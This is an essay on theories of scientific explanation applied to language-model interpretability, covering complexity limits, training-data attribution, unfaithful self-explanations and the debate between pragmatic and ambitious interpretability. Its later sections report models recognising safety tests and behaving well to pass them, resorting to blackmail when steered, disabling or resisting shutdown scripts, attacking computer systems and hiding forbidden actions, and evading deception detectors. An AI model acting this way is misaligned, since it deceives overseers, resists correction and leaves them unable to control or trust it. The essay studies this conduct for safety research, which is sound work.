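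The main objection is that mathematics has no direction, while explanations do. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height, although we can calculate each from the other. *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* (Craver and Povich, 2017) reverses Lange's examples in the same way. If Marta had crossed each bridge exactly once in 1756, it would follow that either none or two of the areas had an odd number of bridges that year. The mathematics is the same, but Marta's walk does not explain the layout of the city. Craver and Povich conclude that the direction of the original explanation must come from facts about the world, such as what produces what.

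Lange replied in 2018 that the non-mathematical fact in a genuine explanation must be part of the task or arrangement in question. The layout of the bridges is part of the task of crossing them, but Marta's walk is not part of what it is for the city to have that layout. Povich answered in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) that the crucial notion, what people understand to be part of a task, is still too obscure. He does not reject the whole category of mathematical explanation, and has since developed his own account of it in a book that DeWitt reviews in *Mark Povich's Rules to Infinity* (2026).

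Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) argue that supposedly mathematical explanations are essentially causal. Lange (2025), in *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations*, rejects their arguments. Whichever side is right, the Königsberg explanation lets us answer what-if questions. For example, we can work out without following a walker's steps that if the city had removed any one bridge, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges and the walk would have been possible.

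### Models that are false but explain

According to quantum mechanics, electrons do not travel in orbits. Yet physicists explain certain peaks in the spectra of atoms in strong magnetic fields by matching each peak to a closed orbit that an electron would follow if classical physics were true. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, uses this case to argue that even a fictional model can explain.

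On her account, an explanation must refer to a scientific model, the model must correctly capture how the outcome depends on other things, and a "justificatory step" must establish where the model can be trusted. She takes the second condition from Woodward but drops his requirement that interventions could reveal the dependence. In a structural-model explanation, the dependence comes from the mathematical structure of a theory, which limits what states or behaviours are possible. For the orbits, the justification comes from a theory that links classical and quantum mechanics.

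Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson object that physicists are only borrowing the mathematics of classical mechanics, and that the fictional orbits explain nothing. Bokulich replies that the physical picture provides understanding that the mathematics alone does not. Her critics also argue that, without appealing to interventions, she cannot rule out explaining a storm by a falling barometer. She responds that every non-causal account faces this problem, and points to a solution she proposed in 2012. *On structural accounts of model-explanations* (2016) questions more generally whether a structural criterion can capture how highly idealised models explain.

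It is not obvious how Bokulich's account of model explanation would replace causal tracing. Grimsley and colleagues suggest using it to think about how neural models connect to the phenomena they represent, which is a different question from why a model gave a particular answer. Among explanations of the network itself, Anthropic's replacement models seem to fit the account well. They are idealised stand-ins for the original network, and researchers justify them by checking their predictions. But the dependence they represent is causal and the checks are interventions, so Bokulich's account includes causal tracing as one kind of model explanation.

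### Details that make no difference

Minimal-model explanations concern behaviour that very different systems share. The standard example is the lattice gas, a crude simulation of a fluid. Particles move one step at a time across a grid of hexagons, each in one of six directions. When particles collide with a total momentum of zero, they turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid works like this, yet with thousands of particles the simulation reproduces much of how real fluids flow, including through a pipe.

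Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that we explain the behaviour the simulation shares with fluids by showing why the differences between the systems are irrelevant. They deny that the simulation explains fluids by having features in common with them. Physicists can show that such differences are irrelevant with a mathematical procedure called renormalisation. In a simple version, they take a grid of particles that each point up or down, divide it into blocks of four, replace each block with its most common direction, rescale the grid and repeat. Each round removes detail. Systems that end up in the same final state belong to one class, and the differences between them do not affect their large-scale behaviour.

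Fluids in the class share three features: particles affect only their neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant, and no direction is special. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that these features do explain the fluids' shared behaviour, and that renormalisation is a way to discover them. He also points out that renormalisation shows that the other details are irrelevant but not why. To learn why liquid crystals fall outside the class, for example, someone has to study liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped particles often give them a preferred direction.

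Lange also objected in 2015 that if the simulation explains water because both belong to the same class, water should explain the simulation equally well. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by saying that neither the simulation nor water explains the other. It says the task is to explain why so many different systems behave alike, which is done by demonstrating that their differences do not matter.

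Grimsley and colleagues think this kind of explanation may be especially promising for language models, because its mathematics does not have to match the parts of a system one by one. It would suit questions such as why networks trained from different random starting points make similar mistakes. But someone would have to show that the differences between the networks are irrelevant. Renormalisation does this for fluids, but nobody seems to have an equivalent procedure for large language models. Grimsley and colleagues also concede that most theories of explanation, including non-causal ones, need explanatory statements that a person can separate and grasp, which are hard to give for deep networks.

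### A limit on what one pass can compute

The best candidate for a mathematical explanation of a language model comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. Some problems seem to need more successive steps as the input grows, so a transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps should fail on long enough examples of them.

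Suppose a model reads a description of a long series of swaps among five cups and must work out where each cup ends up. One quick method is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one remains. For 1,024 swaps this takes 10 rounds, and each doubling of the list adds another round. If each round needs at least one layer, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot finish this method when the list is long enough.

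A cleverer method might avoid the extra rounds. The argument against this uses two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, using gates that can count their active inputs. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve when the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. In both classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. The cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can solve it at every length in a single pass.

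Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. A model can state the positions of the cups after every swap, and each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the text is enough for problems like this one.

This closely resembles the Königsberg case. No choice of weights or amount of training could overcome the limit, but the explanation shows that letting the depth grow with the input or letting the model write things down would. The argument can also be reversed, but then it explains nothing. If a system tracked cups correctly at every length without writing anything down, we could infer that it was not a fixed-depth transformer, but its success would not explain its design.

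The explanation assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody seems to have proved it, even after several related results in late 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Lowengrub (2026) explains in *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* that this is the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem and concerns circuits that compute polynomials by adding and multiplying. It does not by itself separate TC⁰ from NC¹, whose circuits work with true and false. OpenAI also proved a lower bound on how much computation matrix multiplication requires. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The assumption behind the transformer limit may also be settled soon.

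Chen, Peng and Wu also proved, without any such assumption, that a transformer with L layers can apply L functions one after another to a long input only if its internal vectors grow as a power of the input's length (*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, 2024).

A more serious weakness is that the limit on depth does little to explain failures on texts of ordinary length. Even if each round of pairing took three layers, a model with 60 layers could complete 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. If such a model loses track after 50 swaps, the theorem does not explain why. Training probably did not produce weights that use the quick method, and finding out what the model does instead requires looking inside it.

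### What the training task rewards

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues explained the behaviour of models by the task the models were trained on, which is autoregression, or predicting each token from the ones before it. They reasoned that a system that has learned to predict text should lean towards probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

They tested this with a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding procedure is equally easy for common and odd sentences, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was improbable.

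For example, suppose a model's partial decoding favours the right word over a similar wrong one by 10 to 1. The right word keeps that lead if both words are equally likely in that context. But if the wrong word is 100 times as likely, the combined odds favour it by 10 to 1. A perfect decoder would not have this problem, because no prior preference could outweigh certain evidence.

The pattern weakened in reasoning models but did not at first disappear. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was probable. But it did much better than earlier models on rare versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter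 of each word.

These percentages can't be applied to today's much stronger models. Developers now also reward models for right answers during training, so an explanation of this kind has to cover everything that training rewarded, not just prediction.

Biologists give similar explanations. Crows drop walnuts from an average height of about 3 metres. According to Bokulich, the usual explanation is that this height balances the benefit of cracking the shell against the effort of flying higher. Biologists can give this explanation without tracing the ancestry of a particular crow, just as McCoy and colleagues predicted GPT-4's errors without following its training step by step.

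Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are causal. Collin Rice thinks they can work without citing causes, while Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober think they must cite the cause, which for the crows is natural selection. For language models, the causal reading seems more natural, because training produced the weights. Either way, the explanation makes it unsurprising that GPT-4 tends to decode improbable sentences less accurately, but does not identify what went wrong in any particular failure.

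### Causes in the training data

A more specific question is which training examples made a model behave as it does. The answer identifies causes, but they lie in the model's training and not in the run that produced the behaviour. In principle, an experimenter can find them by removing some examples, training the model again and comparing the results. Removing a document may also change the order of the others, so the experimenter has to keep that order fixed. Otherwise the intervention is fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than the factor being tested.

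Retraining a large model for every document would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the result. An influence function calculates how some measure of the model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. Barez and colleagues give a version for large networks:

influence = −(output gradient) × (G + λI)⁻¹ × (example gradient)

The output gradient describes how the measured output changes when each weight changes slightly. The example gradient describes how the model's error on the training example changes. G represents how sharply error on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and λ is a small number that keeps the weights near those values.

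The estimate is accurate only for small changes. For example, if training sets a model's only weight to the average of 1, 2 and 6, the weight is 3. Giving the 6 slightly more importance raises the weight at a rate of 6 − 3 = 3 per unit of importance. Removing the 6 takes away a third of a unit of importance, so the predicted fall is 1 and the predicted weight is 2. The actual weight would be 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

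Other methods avoid inverting the large matrix G + λI. TracIn adds up an example's effects at several saved stages of training. At each stage, it multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the two gradients. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradients are (2, 1) and (3, −1), training on the example should lower the error on the test text by about 0.1 × (2 × 3 − 1 × 1) = 0.5. The datamodels method trains many models on random subsets of the data and uses regression to estimate each example's effect. TRAK approximates these estimates with far fewer models.

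These methods can find influences that a search for matching text would miss. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translated an English passage into Chinese. The passage was about playing frisbee with a dog, but the influential training examples included English sentences about a singer's career, each followed by a Chinese translation.

Barez and colleagues also list serious limits. Errors in the approximation build up over the course of training, results vary between training runs with chance factors such as the order of the data, and applying the method to the largest models takes too much memory and computing power. The version of the influence function given above also estimates what would happen if the model adjusted to the example while staying close to its existing weights and predictions, which is slightly different from what would happen if it were retrained.

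A cruder method is to compare copies of a model saved at different stages of training. This can show when a behaviour appeared, but the timing alone rarely identifies the cause, because many things change between stages.

### Explanations that merely satisfy

Grimsley and colleagues warn that some explanations succeed only by giving people a sense of understanding. Philosophers study this as the psychological side of explanation, and some theories of it don't require the explanation to be true. Grimsley and colleagues call the harmful case "causal fake news", which is harmful because it looks like an account of causes. Some researchers have deliberately built systems that write readable explanations without checking whether they are true. Grimsley and colleagues say these researchers still have to specify what would make an explanation successful if everyone knows it is false.

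Anyone can get such an explanation by asking a chatbot why it gave an answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether these explanations depend on what changed the answer. Small language models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a preceding sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option.

| Model | Increase in choosing the named wrong option |
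|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points |

Without the sentence, the models chose that option about 22 per cent of the time. The expert's supposed opinion was therefore a powerful cause of their answers. But when Eftekharizadeh asked the models why they had chosen the option, three of the four mentioned the expert as a reason in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

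A model that doesn't mention the expert might build its explanation from the answer alone, or it might use the information about the expert without saying so. To distinguish these possibilities, Eftekharizadeh looked for signs that the expert's choice influenced the computation behind the explanation. Three kinds of evidence looked promising in the main group of three models. A few components seemed to account for most of the effect, copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changed the latter, and a direction in the activations predicted which option the expert had named.

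None of the three passed a suitable control. In the strongest case, the direction accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the named option, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a comparable random direction. But Eftekharizadeh then used the same method to fit another direction to shuffled labels, so that it could not represent the expert's choice. Intervening on this direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence had come from the fitting procedure.

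The fourth model passed one of the tests, but that test compared interventions of unequal size. The comparison also changed both the option the expert had named and whether that option matched the model's answer at once, so the two effects cannot be separated. Eftekharizadeh's verdict for the main group is "not established", since the expert's choice might affect the explanations by a route that the tests missed. The evidence that the explanations were incomplete is much stronger, because changing the prompt had already revealed a major cause that the models almost never mentioned. These findings concern only explanations that models gave after answering, so they do not settle how far people can trust the reasoning that a model writes before answering.

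A stricter standard would require the steps of an explanation to match the steps of the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this explanatory faithfulness. They distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, so a plausible explanation can be behaviourally faithful even if its steps differ from the model's.

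### Matching the explanation to the question

People who ask why a model gave a wrong answer may want to know different things. The table uses the example of a model that loses track of the cups.

| Question | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|
| Why can no transformer track the cups at every length in one pass? | Mathematical, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| Why do many differently trained models fail in the same way? | Minimal-model, if someone can show that their differences are irrelevant |
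| Why are unusual wordings harder for the model? | Training task |
| Why is this model worse than another of the same design? | Training data or training stage |
| Did a hint in the prompt change the answer? | Comparing answers with and without the hint |
| By what steps did the model reach this answer? | Causal chain through the model |

Only a causal chain can answer the last question. Knowing that training favours probable words does not show whether the model misread a swap, combined two swaps wrongly or guessed the final position. These failures could produce the same wrong answer but need different fixes. The model could also reach a right answer either by tracking the cups correctly or by luck, and someone who wants to rely on it for other lists needs to know which.

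## Giving up full explanation for tested usefulness

Someone who wants a model to stop giving dangerous advice may not need to know every step that produces the advice. A change that works, and that there is good reason to expect will keep working, might be enough. Researchers can therefore stop seeking a complete causal account and judge their work by whether it succeeds at measurable tasks. Their other options include training more traceable models and looking for non-causal explanations.

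In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, and Nanda had co-written studies of activation patching, self-repair and the subspace illusion. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. Self-repair made the results of interventions harder to interpret, sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and purpose-built models showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for leading systems. Models had also begun to write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which most existing methods handled badly.

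They say that full reverse engineering should be one bet among several, but they do not say it is impossible. They answer "Maybe?" to the question of whether they are giving up, and concede that they are giving up on complete reverse engineering.

### Proxy tasks

The team ultimately aims to make future AI safe, including artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Nobody can experiment on models that do not exist yet, so the researchers choose a more limited goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. They then look for a proxy task, an objective task on a present-day model that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy is good enough if success at it would make them more confident of reaching the goal.

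Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. As Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". The difference between the two is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour:

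v = activation on the test prompt − activation on the real-user prompt

new activation = old activation − α × v

The number α sets the strength of the change. When the researchers subtracted the vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. They had only a very incomplete idea of how the model recognised tests. The method that worked best used a single pair of prompts.

The second example is a failure. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a few features. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, because nobody knew how useful a given reduction in error was. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. The autoencoders were better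 for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person. Steering with those features could make a model invent an answer instead of responding that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know the answer to a simple question.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it ignores the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it could finish a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested a conflict between two instructions. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

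The researchers concluded that Gemini had simply been confused. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit a weak preference for staying on, which a firm enough instruction could outweigh. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the clarification, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The base model could do this checking fairly well once it was given the word "Wait", so the researchers guessed that it had the skill but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning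 model only to decide when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The explanation covers only one step in a long process, but it led to a prediction that could have failed.

### Whether a large model can have a short explanation

Earlier in 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott made a more pessimistic argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. They class AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, non-linear connections. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect that researchers will not explain AI models part by part either.

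They also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short description captured what the model does, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the dangerous ones.

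This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one against explanations of particular behaviours. For example, the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin fits in a sentence and can be used to answer some what-if questions, even though that sentence couldn't replace the model.

The point about rare cases is harder to answer, and the DeepMind team partly accepts it. They think networks contain some understandable structure that drives the main features of behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The field's successes have come from studying that structure, and it has made little progress on the rules of thumb.

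Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and conclude that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts in isolation. But a mechanistic explanation already has to describe how the parts are organised. Representation engineering can miss rare cases too, because it may rely on a pattern found by averaging over many examples. It is, however, quick to test.

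The verdict that the returns from mechanistic research were "roughly nonexistent" was harsh even at the time. Several of the neuron studies that challenge it appeared a year later. The DeepMind team shares much of that disappointment, but credits the field with finding that models plan ahead and with helping to explain deceptive behaviour in real models.

### The case for still aiming at full understanding

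Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up. Gao helped train the weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, but the essay is his personal opinion. One of his reasons is that outward behaviour may not distinguish between hypotheses, for example when a model might be pretending to be well behaved. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state, and often reveals wrong assumptions that the programmer hadn't noticed making.

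His other reason is that future models will probably differ a great deal from current ones. Someone who repairs software by switching settings until it works has no idea when it will break again. If researchers know why a safety method works, they can better predict which changes would make it fail.

Gao also argues that ambitious research does get feedback, because researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and measure how much worse the model becomes. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he can think of, so researchers use weaker measures and tighten them as the methods improve. He sees smaller circuits as a sign of progress. The 26 attention heads that complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" contain 1,664 channels (the single numbers in a head's vectors), while the sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar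 complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this compares an existing model with models built to be interpretable. The doubts about pruned circuits also apply to this comparison.

His next target is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He admits that full understanding "might not even be possible". In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the interpretability company Goodfire is more confident and believes engineers can make even the most advanced systems understandable.

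One reader who commented on Gao's essay asked what full understanding would mean. No person could hold every detail of a large model in mind. They could perhaps look up whatever a question required, but to be certain of the answer they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturned it. If good approximate arguments are enough, the goal of full understanding starts to look like the pragmatic one. This seems right about certainty, but the two goals can still differ in degree, because one approximate account can cover much more of what a model does than another.

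Another commenter argued that the more complete account would help developers tell whether they have removed deception from a model. If they train the model until an internal signal of deception disappears, they may instead have taught it to deceive without producing that signal. An account of how the deception arises might also be harder to evade through training.

Practical work can also require causal explanation. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into finding out why. Nanda expects similar cases. If a model puts a security hole into important monitoring software, people will need a rigorous account of whether it was confused or malicious before they can respond properly, and a steering vector that prevents the next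 incident would not provide that account.

### What success at a proxy task supports

Joshi and colleagues, who want researchers to match their causal claims to their evidence, object that success at a proxy is little evidence of anything else unless it rules out other accounts of the model's internals. Two accounts might both predict success at the proxy, while only one predicts success at the real goal. They give the example of probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which worked on familiar data but failed when the data changed. They attribute the failure to the training data, which did not determine which features the probe should rely on.

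A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe for harmful requests can use two properties of a request, whether it is harmful and whether it contains slang, each recorded as 0 or 1. It flags a request if this score is above 0.5:

score = a × harm + (1 − a) × slang

In the training data, all the harmful requests contain slang and none of the harmless ones do. Every value of a from 0 to 1 then gives perfect results, so the data cannot show which value is best.

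| Request | Score if a = 0.8 | Score if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with slang (training) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, no slang (training) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, no slang (new) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmless, with slang (new) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first probe gets both new requests right and the second gets both wrong, although their training scores were indistinguishable.

Nobody on the pragmatic side seems to have replied to this directly, but the DeepMind team had already discussed the danger that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy may learn only its quirks. A lie detector that catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss real deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy if it stops tracking the goal.

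Both sides draw on the same kind of result. Autoencoder probes performed poorly on new data, which helped persuade the DeepMind team to put less effort into autoencoders, so the team thought the proxy task had served its purpose. Joshi and colleagues want to predict such failures by working out which properties the data don't separate. That would be valuable where testing is impossible, as it is for future models. But the prediction depends on knowing what else varies with the property of interest. In the example, someone has to think of slang, whether they are checking a theorem's assumptions or designing a harder test.

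Joshi and colleagues also accept that some tasks require less precise recovery of a model's features than others. Sorting inputs into two classes requires recovering the features only up to a linear mixture, because a mixture can still separate the classes. Steering requires finding the subspace that a group of related concepts shares, and editing a single fact requires isolating individual features. A pragmatist can therefore meet their demand for one task without identifying everything in the model.

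### Causes without a known chain

Researchers can identify a cause without tracing the full chain from it to its effect. People can establish that a thermostat dial is a cause of a room's temperature by turning it, without knowing whether it controls a gas boiler or a heat pump. By Woodward's standard, the position of Sonnet 4.5's activations along the steering vector is likewise a cause of misbehaviour, since changing it raised the rate. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a "control handle".

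This response therefore does not help anyone who accepts the first argument of Grimsley and colleagues. If surgical interventions on a network's parts were impossible, nobody could show that a steering vector causes anything either. The pragmatists stop short of tracing the full causal chain because it is complex and tracing it takes a lot of resources.

Researchers who know what inside a model controls a behaviour can predict what will happen when they change it, at least on inputs like those they have tested. For example, the DeepMind team cites the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. Removing that direction should therefore make the model comply with harmful requests, and it does. But the finding doesn't explain how the model judges that a request is harmful, so researchers can't use it to predict which new wordings of a harmful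 request the model will fail to recognise.

The effect may also fade on new inputs. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on related but distinct tasks, though some studies have found that they carry over. Someone who doesn't know what a vector changes inside the model can't say whether it will work on a new task.

The Sonnet 4.5 result has a further ambiguity, which the DeepMind team points out. Subtracting the vector may have removed the model's belief that it was in a test, and so revealed how it would behave in real use. Or the vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it produced misbehaviour that would never otherwise have occurred. The team thinks the second account is wrong, but both predict the rise from 0 to 8 per cent. Steering the model in situations that it already takes to be real would help to separate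 them:

| Where researchers subtract the vector | If it only removes the belief | If it also encourages misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| In a safety test | Misbehaviour rises | Misbehaviour rises |
| In a situation the model takes to be real | Little change | Misbehaviour rises |

Several vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not make it resort to blackmail in a scenario where other vectors did. If researchers had kept whichever vector produced the most blackmail, they might have selected one that itself caused the blackmail. The DeepMind team therefore says that researchers should choose a vector by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, and then measure the rate of misbehaviour.
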